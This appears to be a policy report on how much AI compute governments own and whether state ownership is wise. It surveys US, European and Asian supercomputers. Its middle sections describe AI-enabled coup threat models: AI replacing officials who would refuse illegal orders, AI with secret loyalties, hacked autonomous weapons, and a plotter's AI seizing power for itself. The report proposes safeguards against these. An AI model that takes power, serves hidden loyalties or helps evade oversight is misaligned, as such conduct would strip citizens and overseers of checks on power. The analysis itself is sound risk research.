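A supporter of ownership can answer that a contract gives the government a remedy only after a supplier breaks it. Damages are little use to a commander whose system has stopped during a battle, and cancelling the contract may make matters worse, because the agency then loses the tool for good. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and was still finishing in September, about six months after the order. That is fairly quick for a large organisation changing software, but it would be a very long interruption in a war.

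The government can close most of this gap in advance. It can require a cloud company to keep the model on an isolated network, employ only cleared staff, reserve capacity and hand over operation of the site in an emergency. It can also keep a rival's model ready on the same machines. With all these measures, renting would give nearly the same assurance as owning in the short run. The company could still refuse to renew or raise its price when the contract ended, and its staff would still operate the machines until the government took over. Ownership removes both risks, but how much that matters depends on how likely an American company is to defy its own government in wartime. The Anthropic case provides little evidence on this because Anthropic never cut off a model in use.

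### Ageing chips, idle machines and slow purchasing

A government that buys chips also owns them as they become outdated. NVIDIA's A100s can still do everything they could when new, but a rival with the same number of Blackwells has about eight times as much computing power, measured in H100e. A renter can switch to newer hardware when its contract ends, but it still pays for ageing through its rent, because the cloud company has to recover what it paid for the old chips. The main advantage of renting is flexibility, which matters most to an agency that can't predict what it will need in three years.

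Government machines may also stand idle. An owner pays for a chip all year, while a customer renting by the hour pays only when using it. Owning is cheaper when:

*fraction of the year in use > yearly cost of owning ÷ price of renting for a full year*

Suppose a chip costs $12,000 a year to own, including power, staff and a year's share of the purchase price, and $20,000 a year to rent around the clock. Owning is then cheaper if the agency uses the chip more than 60% of the time. At 80% use, a full year's worth of computing costs $15,000 on an owned chip. At 30% use, it costs $40,000, twice the rental price.

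This objection is strong for routine office work and much weaker for wartime reserves. An agency that wants guaranteed extra capacity in a crisis has to pay for chips it doesn't need most of the time, whether it buys them or pays a cloud company to hold them back. It could lend idle machines to researchers, as the national laboratories do, but a machine that holds secret data is hard to share.

Slow purchasing is a problem for both approaches, because it delays cloud contracts and software licences as well as hardware. According to the summary of NSPM-11 in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, AI is developing faster than military procurement systems can accommodate. But a government that builds its own data centre also has to get money from Congress, find a site and secure enough electricity, and the chips may be a generation old by the time it opens.

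### The civilian case for public compute

Another argument for public compute is largely civilian. For *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about government programmes. Supporters of these programmes want to give universities and smaller companies the computing power that only the largest technology companies can now afford. They hope this will lead to more competition and more independent research, including research on AI safety. Some also want their country to keep up in an AI race, which can conflict with spreading access widely.

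Davies and Vipra define public compute as government money that gives particular groups access to computing, and it often involves no state ownership. They find four main forms. A government can run general-purpose supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does, or provide machines specifically for AI, as Britain does through its AI Research Resource. It can support a network of smaller data centres, some of them private. Or it can give researchers and companies vouchers to spend with commercial clouds, as India does.

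Vouchers are the simplest to introduce, but they may just subsidise the companies that already dominate the market, and they leave the country as dependent on foreign suppliers as before. Public machines have a milder version of the same problem because the government usually buys the chips from a dominant supplier. Large public projects are also hard to coordinate, and officials have to specify the hardware long before anyone uses it. The study recommends long-term, flexible funding. For example, a government could commit money for ten years but choose the chips shortly before each purchase.

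The study says general-purpose public supercomputers support "digital sovereignty" in critical areas such as the military, so the civilian and security arguments overlap, but they lead to different rules about access. A machine meant to widen research should be open to outsiders, with scientists or an independent body choosing the projects, while one meant to guarantee military capacity has to put the military's work first. If a government builds only the research machine, its share of the country's AI compute rises, but its security services can't decide what any of the new chips run.

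## The view that compute under security-service command removes a check on power

Some researchers think it would be dangerous if a security service alone could decide what to run on a large stock of AI chips. A government that wants to abuse its power currently needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse. If AI did those people's work on the government's own machines, fewer people would be able to refuse.

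Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The report covers military coups, in which officers take power by force or the threat of it, and executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the limits on their power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but Davidson said in an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025, *46*) that executive coups are a more realistic danger. Venezuela became authoritarian this way after decades as a fairly healthy democracy.

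### From human cooperation to owned machines

The argument starts from the premise that even dictators depend on many soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. This part of the argument has good historical support. In 1973 two senior officials at the US Justice Department left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss a prosecutor, and soldiers have often refused to join coups.

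But coups don't always need many active participants. Forethought notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only 10 carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the armed forces did not stop them. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument that plotters win by convincing other soldiers that the coup has already succeeded, since soldiers don't want to end up on the losing side. A government's protection therefore depends more on how many people might resist a coup than on how many the plotters must recruit.

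The next claim is that AI can replace many of these people. Forethought gives reasons why armies and governments would want this, such as military competition and the wish for more obedient staff, but it assumes that AI will become good enough and doesn't show it. Its report is about systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and robots that can do a soldier's job. It says such AI would have to be much more advanced than the AI of April 2025, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

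AI running in a government data centre could do some of this work, such as reading intercepted messages, identifying opponents, drafting orders or searching for software flaws, but it couldn't occupy a parliament building. Government compute would therefore probably help a slow executive coup before it helped a sudden military one.

The AI would also have to obey. Forethought expects a lot of pressure to train government AI to follow the law, but worries that it will fail in a crisis. In one of its scenarios, officials rush to buy military robots during a confrontation with a rival power. They train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether the instructions are legal. If AI replaced the operators too, nobody would make that judgement unless designers had built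 it into the AI.

If a company owns the machines, someone outside the government can still refuse, notice or report an abuse. The evidence is strongest for refusal, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Noticing is much harder. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what officials ask the AI to do. A cloud company may know how many chips an agency is using but not what for, which would leave it unable to report an abuse.

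A security service that owns its machines and has a suitable model doesn't need the company's consent. This follows almost directly from the definition of security-service command, so the argument depends mainly on the service having a suitable model. An agency could retrain an openly released model to refuse less. Forethought writes mainly about who controls AI systems, so this section extends its argument from models to chips.

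Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". The estimate covers coups by company executives as well as by political leaders, and it doesn't separate out the risk that would come from state-owned chips.

### Why it matters how services divide the chips

Rulers who fear their own armies have long built up rival forces, such as presidential guards and militarised police, outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. If it works for soldiers, it might also work for compute, and then the check on power would depend on how compute is divided among rival services as well as on how much they hold in total.

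De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied counterbalancing using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who used it, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist rather than because rival forces found it hard to coordinate. But counterbalancing did not make attempts less frequent, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. De Bruin's summary of a later book, in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), adds that rival forces cause resentment in the army and make a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war.

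Suppose a country's security services own 40,000 H100e, slightly less than El Capitan. Forethought assumes that an AI system thinking at human speed would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. One H100e provides about 2 × 10¹⁵ at peak speed, so the stock could run between 800 and 8 million such systems. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the middle of the range, it could run 80,000. These figures are upper limits because chips rarely reach their peak speed.

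The share of compute under security-service command is the same whether one service holds the whole stock or four services each hold enough for 20,000 agents. Suppose that each service's chief independently has a 10% chance of being willing to join an illegal plan. The table gives the chance that willing chiefs control enough agents to carry it out.

| Agents the plan needs | One service holds all 80,000 | Four services hold 20,000 each |
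|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 15,000 | 10% | 34% |

Dividing the chips helps a great deal if the plan needs 50,000 agents, because at least three chiefs would have to agree. If 15,000 are enough, dividing the chips makes an attempt more likely, because any one of the four chiefs could start it. But the other three services would have 60,000 agents between them, and some of those services might resist. This resembles De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail but no less frequent.

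The example depends heavily on the chiefs deciding independently. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes the observation that plotters who can coordinate well in advance may simply announce that they have taken power. The division would also offer little protection if all four services ran models from the same developer and someone had tampered with those models. Davidson suggests having AI from different developers check each other. For instance, one company's system might control a robot while another company's system could shut it down.

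Counterbalancing protects rulers from their armies, but in an executive coup the ruler is the threat. A president who appoints all the security chiefs could choose loyalists, and dividing the chips among them would then protect only the president. To guard against an executive coup, some of the compute would have to be controlled by a body whose members the president can't dismiss, such as a legislature, a court or a regional government.

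Even for military coups, the historical evidence applies only loosely to AI, because a rival data centre can only help people who are able to act, whereas a rival regiment can block a road itself. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said she had never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and wanted more extensive analysis of De Bruin's data.

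A government that wants to divide its compute among several services would find it easier to do so early, because a service that has never had all the chips has less to lose from sharing them. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) discusses the danger that an army will retaliate when a dictator splits up the security forces, and argues that the dictator's success depends on timing.

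### Whether companies are any safer

Companies could misuse AI compute too, and they own far more of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new AI system and gradually use it to gain power. Forethought thinks company leaders are the people most likely to create AI with secret loyalties, meaning AI that appears to serve its users while working for someone else. A government with no compute of its own might struggle to detect or respond to such misuse.

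Companies may also give in to a government. Davidson thinks the companies could have a weak bargaining position if a president demanded AI without guardrails. One company's refusal may only delay the government, since the Pentagon turned to other suppliers after Anthropic refused.

A supporter of Forethought's argument can accept all this. An AI company has no soldiers and no power to arrest anyone, whereas a security service may have both. Davidson knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer had staged a coup with its own weapons. A manufacturer would need soldiers to use them and would have to collude with several others. AI could weaken both protections, but a company would still have to get its systems into the armed forces or build its own force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists foreign enemies, people at the companies that build automated militaries, and those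 already in power as possible threats, so guarding against only one of them isn't enough.

When a private company owns the compute, a security service needs the company's agreement to use it. Even a company that gives in may first take weeks, argue in public or go to court. Private ownership is clearly not safe in itself, and this check is modest, but a service with its own chips and model would not face it at all.

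### Whether public oversight is enough

Government machines are subject to controls that private ones are not. A legislature can refuse to pay for a government cluster, auditors can inspect it, and courts can order an agency to stop using it illegally. Voters can't remove the head of a cloud company. On this view, relying on a company to restrain an elected government is undemocratic, and it is better to make the government's own controls work.

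Davidson accepts part of this. Very little constrains AI companies today, and no specific rules stop a president from demanding unrestricted AI from them, so a carefully designed government project could be safer than the present arrangement. But Davidson thinks several regulated projects would be safer still, because they could check one another.

The main reply is that public oversight is often weak in practice. According to Forethought, legislatures often lack both access to government AI and the capacity to understand it. Courts usually hear about an abuse after it has happened. An executive coup also works by taking over the bodies meant to stop it. Officials who refuse illegal orders have partly made up for these weaknesses, but AI might replace them.

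This view is more convincing for a secret cluster than for a publicly known supercomputer at a national laboratory. Many outsiders know what the laboratory's machine is for, and scientists would complain if the army took it over. A secret cluster may have only a few overseers, who depend on the agency for their information.

### Whether a small share could matter

The security services' share of a country's compute may be too small to be dangerous. If the country in the example had 10 million H100e, its services would hold 0.4% of the total. They couldn't train a leading model, and everyone else would have about 250 times as much compute for defence. Forethought itself says that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same AI capabilities.

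But even 0.4% of a very large stock of compute could run 80,000 AI agents, on the middle estimate. An agent can work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee, so these agents would work as many hours as nearly 390,000 people. That would be an enormous staff for an intelligence agency. This reply is much weaker on the lowest estimate, which would give the agency only 800 agents.

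A government's share of AI compute matters most when two sides use AI against each other, such as when one looks for software flaws and the other repairs them. The absolute amount matters more for surveillance. Google having far more chips doesn't slow down an agency that is reading the messages of 50,000 journalists and activists, and those chips would help the journalists only if someone used them for that purpose.

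A small force can also succeed if everyone else stays passive. Davidson argues that a plotter could win with 10% of a country's military AI if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. But that argument is about armed robots, and controlling 10% of the data centres would not give a plotter the same power.

### Criticism of the coup scenario

One criticism is that a person who used AI to seize power might not keep it. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that plotters would have to trust their AI and would have few people to help them control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. Davidson agrees that this could happen but points out that the coup would already have succeeded. The risk would probably deter only plotters who knew that their AI was unreliable.

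The focus on coups may also be too narrow. Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told Qureshi in December 2025 that power could also become concentrated gradually, without anyone deliberately seizing it. Government compute could contribute through ordinary, lawful decisions. For example, an agency might replace its analysts with AI to save money and only later find that nobody is left who would question an order.

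*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws at scale, makes it more plausible that someone could hack an army's autonomous weapons and use them in a coup. Forethought described this possibility in 2025 but said that armies did not yet have enough fully autonomous weapons for it to work. A better hacking model doesn't change the number of weapons available. The plotter also wouldn't need to own chips, because a plotter with access to the model could run it on rented ones.

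### Safeguards for government systems

Forethought wants governments to adopt rules before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. It says government AI should not serve a party or a politician's private interests, and armies should buy AI systems from several suppliers that do not all depend on the same AI developer. It also says no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent that, governments could put junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general has to act through those officers. They could also require several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

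More tentatively, the report suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also proposes that each weapon have a human-controlled remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Several proposals apply directly to compute. AI projects should tell trusted outsiders, including legislators from all the major parties, who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. When AI does AI research, jobs that need a lot of compute should get closer review and require approval from more people. Forethought advises against a government bringing all leading AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does so, legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, and the legislature might also have to approve its senior appointments.

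The preference for several suppliers is consistent with NSPM-11. But Forethought also wants contracts to limit what the government can do with AI and to let companies veto dangerous uses. This conflicts with NSPM-11's penalties for restrictive suppliers.

Contracts can't prevent misuse if an agency runs its own model on its own chips. The agency would need internal controls instead, such as usage logs that its director can't delete and an inspector who reports to the legislature. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but still expects them to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because other powerful people would object to losing their oversight.

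Training AI to follow the law is difficult because, in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. Filan also worries that perfectly law-abiding AI could make a country too stable, and notes that the United States began with an illegal revolt. Davidson agrees that people must remain able to change the rules. Forethought recommends testing AI on very many unusual cases before deployment. It warns against training AI to defer completely to a committee that interprets the rules, because the committee could then stage a coup itself.

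## How much national laboratories and public computing centres own

All these arguments depend on how much AI compute governments have. The compute in research laboratories is the easiest to count, because laboratories usually want people to know about their machines. They announce which chips they are buying and submit test results to the TOP500 ranking, which many companies don't do.

The large public research machines running in the United States in December 2026 total about 125,000 H100e. CoreWeave alone owned almost seven times that much a year earlier. Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne, could bring the total close to a million H100e if the government turns out to own it.

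### The main American machines

Most of these machines belong to the Department of Energy. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

| Machine and site | Owner | AI chips | H100e | Status, December 2026 | Secret work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Argonne | DOE | 64,000 Intel Max | 54,000 | Running | No |
| El Capitan, Livermore | DOE (NNSA) | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | Running | Mostly |
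| Frontier, Oak Ridge | DOE | 38,000 AMD MI250X | 7,000 | Running | No |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Unclear | 2,500 to 6,600 AMD MI355X (estimate) | 6,000 to 17,000 | Running since November | No |
| Horizon, Texas | University of Texas | 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 10,000 | Open to early users | No |
| Equinox, Argonne | Unclear | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | 25,000 | Probably not yet in use | No |
| Solstice, Argonne | Unclear | 100,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin | 840,000 | Planned, no date | Mainly open science |
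| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Probably DOE | AMD, number unknown | Unknown | Due in 2028 | No |
| Mission, Los Alamos | DOE (NNSA) | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, number unknown | Unknown | Due in 2027 or 2028 | Yes |
| Vision, Los Alamos | DOE (NNSA) | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, number unknown | Unknown | Due in 2027 or 2028 | No |

A machine's place in the TOP500 is a poor guide to its AI capacity. Frontier ranks third, with three-quarters of El Capitan's measured speed, but it has only about a sixth of El Capitan's H100e. Its MI250X chips process 8-bit and 16-bit numbers at the same speed, about 383 teraflops, so each counts as only 0.19 H100e. AMD designed them before 8-bit arithmetic became so important for AI.

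Aurora's rating, by contrast, probably overstates its capacity for AI. Intel rates Aurora's chips at 1,678 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or 0.85 H100e each, which makes it the largest public research machine in the country on paper. But Aurora comes second to El Capitan on HPL-MxP, one of the ranking's tests, which lets machines do much of the work at lower precision, as AI does, according to TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe’s first exascale system* (2025).

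El Capitan's chip count is easier to check. TOP500 (2026) lists the machine with 11,340,000 cores, counting both the 24 ordinary processor cores and the 228 graphics units in each MI300A chip. This implies 45,000 chips, close to the 44,800 calculated earlier from the machine's peak speed.

Lux is newer, and its size has to be estimated. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, puts it at number 14 in November, with MI355X chips. Number 12 scored 342.6 petaflops and number 24 scored 132, so Lux's score must be between those. El Capitan reaches about two-thirds of its theoretical peak on the same test. If Lux does too, its peak is between 200 and 520 petaflops. At AMD's rating of 78.6 teraflops per chip, that means between 2,500 and 6,600 chips, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Lux could therefore easily have more AI capacity than Frontier, which ranks 11 places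 higher.

Horizon belongs to a state university, and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for it. In *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, Yarbrough (2026) reports that the foundation calls Horizon its largest investment ever in computing infrastructure. With Horizon, the university's computing centre has nearly 5,500 GPUs and more computing power than any other American university. By comparison, xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

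The table leaves out smaller machines. Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has about 7,000 A100s, equivalent to about 2,000 H100e, and Tuolumne, a smaller version of El Capitan, has about 4,600 MI300As. Together with a few others, they might add 10,000 H100e. The Berkeley lab has also ordered a Vera Rubin machine called Doudna.

Public supercomputing is growing slowly compared with the AI industry. TOP500 (2026) reports only 27 new machines in November, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten since June. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4% in those six months, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report on the list. By comparison, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The comparison isn't exact, since the ranking measures 64-bit speed and includes some company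 machines, but public owners are the most likely to submit their new systems, and few of them had a large one to submit.

### Open science and nuclear weapons laboratories

Argonne and Oak Ridge are open science laboratories. Researchers in fields such as fusion, materials and climate use their largest machines and generally publish the results. Livermore and Los Alamos design nuclear weapons, and TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists Livermore's El Capitan under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so the weapons laboratories rely on simulation to judge whether old warheads still work. El Capitan mainly runs these simulations, which are secret.

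El Capitan has about a third of the 125,000 H100e now running, so any count of American state-owned compute depends heavily on the weapons laboratories. The machine is used mainly for simulation, so its capacity is not a measure of how much AI work the laboratories do.

Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, is also getting two new machines, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) expects Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to finish them in 2027 and 2028 but doesn't specify which comes first. Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity* gives 2027 as the date for running classified applications, so Mission, the national security machine, is probably first. NNSA planned to test a first Vera Rubin processor server at the laboratory in the summer of 2026.

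The NNSA's announcement doesn't give the number of GPUs in either machine. Each Vera Rubin chip equals about 8.4 H100e, so 5,200 chips would match El Capitan's AI capacity. An order of ordinary size for Mission could therefore double the weapons laboratories' AI capacity.

The work of weapons laboratories and open laboratories overlaps more than the table shows. Vision will do open science at a weapons laboratory. NVIDIA said in 2025 that Solstice, at an open laboratory, would support applications in security as well as science and energy. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that faster design of weapons systems is one of the national challenges listed by the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up research with AI. An open laboratory might do some of that work, but ownership of the chips doesn't determine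 who can order it to.

### Whether Equinox is running

Equinox was supposed to be the first of the two Argonne machines to arrive. When the department announced both in October 2025, it said construction of Equinox would start immediately, and Verdict reported that Argonne expected it to be running in the first half of 2026.

In May 2026 NVIDIA wrote that Equinox was "being stood up now" with 10,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, in a report on a public talk by the energy secretary and Ian Buck, an NVIDIA vice president. But Argonne National Laboratory describes both machines as still in the planning stages, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* puts them in the early stages of development. Neither Argonne page is dated, so both may be older than NVIDIA's report.

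The best recent evidence about Equinox is indirect. On 20 November 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. If that is right, Equinox was not yet open to users. This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from a technology journalist writing about a different machine, and engineers may well have been testing Equinox by then. It is safer to leave Equinox's 25,000 H100e out of the running total for December 2026 and add them once Argonne announces that researchers are using it.

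### Who owns Solstice

Solstice's change from Blackwell to Vera Rubin chips raised its planned capacity from about 253,000 H100e to an estimated 840,000, an increase equal to the capacity of 13 El Capitans. The change is probably real, because Buck stated the new speed on stage with the head of the department due to receive the machine, but a public remark is less binding than a contract.

The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a new model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". It gives no price and no breakdown of how the partners will split the cost.

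The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. At that rate Solstice would cost roughly $3.5 billion, and newer chips are likely to be more expensive. The department's previous largest machines cost about $600 million each. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced just over $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission, and Solstice alone could use up most of that. The department seems unlikely to be buying the whole machine by itself, although the estimate for Colossus could be wrong by a factor of three.

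The building is a further cost. Argonne plans to put Equinox in its existing computing centre but has said only that Solstice will be on its campus. Horizon's new data centre in Texas has 20 megawatts of power for 4,000 GPUs and the ordinary processors due to be added in 2027. Solstice would have 25 times as many GPUs, so it could need several hundred megawatts.

The announcements don't name a legal owner for the chips. Argonne National Laboratory said it was working with NVIDIA "to acquire" Tara, one of three smaller AI systems it announced on the same day, which suggests an ordinary purchase. None of the announcements used that word for Solstice. The difference is consistent with another kind of arrangement, but one verb in a press release is weak evidence.

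Even less is known about what Oracle gets. The phrase "shared computing power" suggests that companies will be able to use part of the machine, and Oracle may plan to sell its part to customers, since it already rents out computing. The department also linked the project to an executive order that speeds up federal permits for data centres. A quickly approved site on a federal campus could be valuable to a cloud company short of places to build. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, spoke of delivering "sovereign" AI capabilities with Oracle's cloud, which doesn't settle what the company will receive. ITPro asked Oracle for technical details of its involvement but had received none when it published *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*.

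At least three arrangements would fit these facts. The department could own the machine and let its partners use some of it in return for money or cheap chips. Oracle could own it and give the department a guaranteed portion. (Oracle already sells a service in which it installs and runs its own cloud hardware inside a customer's building.) Or each side could own the chips it paid for. Scientists at Argonne might not notice any difference, but the effect on the count of American state-owned compute is enormous:

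| Who owns the Argonne machines | US public research total once both are running, H100e |
|---|---|
| Companies own Equinox and Solstice | 125,000 |
| DOE owns Equinox only | 150,000 |
| DOE owns Equinox and half of Solstice | 570,000 |
| DOE owns both | 990,000 |

The largest total is eight times the smallest. No other uncertainty about the laboratories, including those over Aurora's chips and the size of Lux, affects the total nearly as much. Putting Solstice in a "mixed" category, like the one in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, would avoid the problem but leave the largest machine on the government's list in neither column.

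The department said when it had bought earlier supercomputers, and it would have had good reason to do the same if it had bought this one outright. That and the likely cost suggest some private ownership, but this is little more than a guess, and a published contract could prove it wrong.

Solstice has no completion date, so none of its capacity belongs in a total for December 2026. Its 840,000 H100e would be about 4% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but about 1.4% of the world's stock if that stock triples again before Solstice opens.

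The same doubt applies to Lux on a smaller scale. Fierce Network reports that the $1 billion for Lux and Discovery combines public and private funding, and that Oracle is helping to build Lux. Roach describes the two as a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, which makes it sound as if the government is paying the full amount. Taking Lux out would lower the running total by 6,000 to 17,000 H100e. Discovery is due for delivery in 2028 and won't be open to users until 2029.

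### The Genesis Mission's inventory of federal computing

A federal inventory due by 22 February 2026 might have settled some of this. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, which created the Genesis Mission, gave the energy secretary 90 days to identify the federal computing, storage and networking resources that could support the mission, including the Energy Department's own supercomputers, cloud systems, and whatever its industry partners could offer.

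It is unclear whether the department finished or released the list. The order required the secretary to identify the resources, and an internal document would meet that requirement. The department has been much more public about the rest of the programme. Burt describes a consortium of more than 340 members, a plan for a quantum computer by 2028, and a first round of 278 funded projects.

Even a complete list would probably not show how much compute the state owns. It would cover resources "available to support" a science programme, and an intelligence agency would have little reason to offer its machines. It would also include compute that the government can use but doesn't own. Microsoft, for example, has promised researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years. If renting an H100 costs $20,000 a year, that would pay for about 670 of them for the full three years.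 The list could legitimately include these chips, although Microsoft would own them.

The most useful disclosure for measuring ownership would give each machine's chip type, number of chips and legal owner. None of this is especially sensitive for an open science laboratory, and most of it is already public. For Equinox and Solstice, the main missing detail is the owner's name.

### Public machines in Europe and Asia

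Other countries have smaller public research machines of the same kind. Most of the figures below come from the operators' chip counts, but the H100e figures for Zenith and HANGANG are estimates based on their TOP500 results.

| Machine | Country | Owner | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | EuroHPC, an EU body | NVIDIA GH200 | 24,000 |
| Alps | Switzerland | ETH Zurich | NVIDIA GH200 | 11,000 |
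| Isambard-AI | Britain | University of Bristol | NVIDIA GH200 | 5,400 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | EuroHPC | NVIDIA H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Italy | EuroHPC | NVIDIA A100 | 4,000 |
| Zenith (two systems) | Britain | University of Cambridge | AMD MI355X | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| LUMI | Finland | EuroHPC | AMD MI250X | 2,300 |
| HANGANG | South Korea | KISTI, a state institute | NVIDIA GH200 | 8,000 |
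| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | AIST, a state institute | NVIDIA H200 | 6,100 |
| Fugaku | Japan | RIKEN, a state institute | None | 0 |
| LineShine | China | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen | None | 0 |

The European machines in the table total about 55,000 H100e, roughly the same as Aurora alone. JUPITER has more than 40% of that, though its roughly 24,000 chips would be a modest order for a hyperscaler. It is one of the five machines in the world that exceed an exaflop on the TOP500's main test, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* treats it as part of a new era of such machines.

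EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and its member states, complicates national totals. It owns JUPITER, although the machine is in Germany and German ministries helped to pay for it. It also owns LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. All four machines are clearly state-owned, but none belongs to a single national government. A count of what Germany or Italy owns could reasonably include all, half or none of the EuroHPC machine in that country.

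The British government paid for Isambard-AI, and James (2026) reports in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* that Cambridge's two Zenith systems entered the ranking in June at numbers 67 and 68. But British universities are independent charities, so the machines they own are public compute without strictly being state-owned. The University of Texas is a state body, so Horizon counts in the American total.

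Few sources give these machines as a share of national capacity, but a rough estimate is possible for Britain. ITPro reports that NVIDIA plans to have 120,000 Blackwell chips in the country by the end of 2026, as part of an £11 billion investment. If the plan is completed, those chips will provide about 300,000 H100e. Isambard-AI and Zenith together have 7,000 to 10,000, or around 3% of that. Counting Britain's other private data centres would lower the public share, while a delay to the plan would raise it.

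Fugaku, Japan's best-known public supercomputer, led the TOP500 from 2020 to 2022. It uses general-purpose processors and has no AI chips. In November 2025, the highest Japanese entry on HPL-MxP, the low-precision test closest to AI work, was CHIE-4, which belongs to the telecoms company SoftBank. It came fifth in the world, behind JUPITER and the three big machines at American government laboratories.

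The gap between TOP500 rank and AI capacity is widest in China. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500's main test, reaches 2.198 exaflops with no GPUs. Its 13.8 million cores are in about 45,000 general-purpose processors. It can run neural networks, but it adds nothing to a count of AI chips. An estimate of government AI compute based on TOP500 speeds would give LineShine more weight than El Capitan, although LineShine's speed is almost no help in estimating how many AI chips the Chinese state owns.

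The only large new system that China reported in the November list is a cloud system from China Telecom, a state-owned company. According to ServerNews, it uses accelerators from the Chinese chipmaker MetaX. It is a commercial platform, so it doesn't belong with the research machines, but a survey of laboratories would miss this kind of state-owned AI compute.

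## How much militaries and intelligence agencies own

Armed forces and intelligence agencies publish much less about their computers than research laboratories do. The US armed forces have disclosed AI chips totaling roughly 1,000 H100e, about 2% of El Capitan's capacity. They certainly own more, because the Pentagon has complained to Congress about its scattered GPU clusters without listing them. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion to build something better, but by early December Congress had not passed a law funding it.

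### Machines the US armed forces disclose

The Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program buys supercomputers for the Army, Navy and Air Force, including those at the Army centre in Vicksburg. The machines mostly run engineering simulations, so they have mainly general-purpose processors and only a few GPUs. Blueback, a Navy machine at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, has more than 250,000 ordinary processor cores, but only 24 small NVIDIA GPUs and 128 of the AMD chips used in El Capitan, which has 45,000 of them. Blueback's AI capacity is about 130 H100e. Several older machines in the programme have NVIDIA A100s or earlier chips, but even 1,000 A100s would add only 300 H100e.

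The Air Force Research Laboratory launched a newer machine, Flyer, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio in 2026. It cost $20 million and has about 186,000 cores and 800 terabytes of memory, according to a Russian report on the launch, *ВВС США запустили суперкомпьютер, который заменяет 500 лет работы ноутбука* (Antipov, 2026). The Air Force wants to use it to design hypersonic aircraft and train AI models, among other things. The published figures don't include the number of AI chips.

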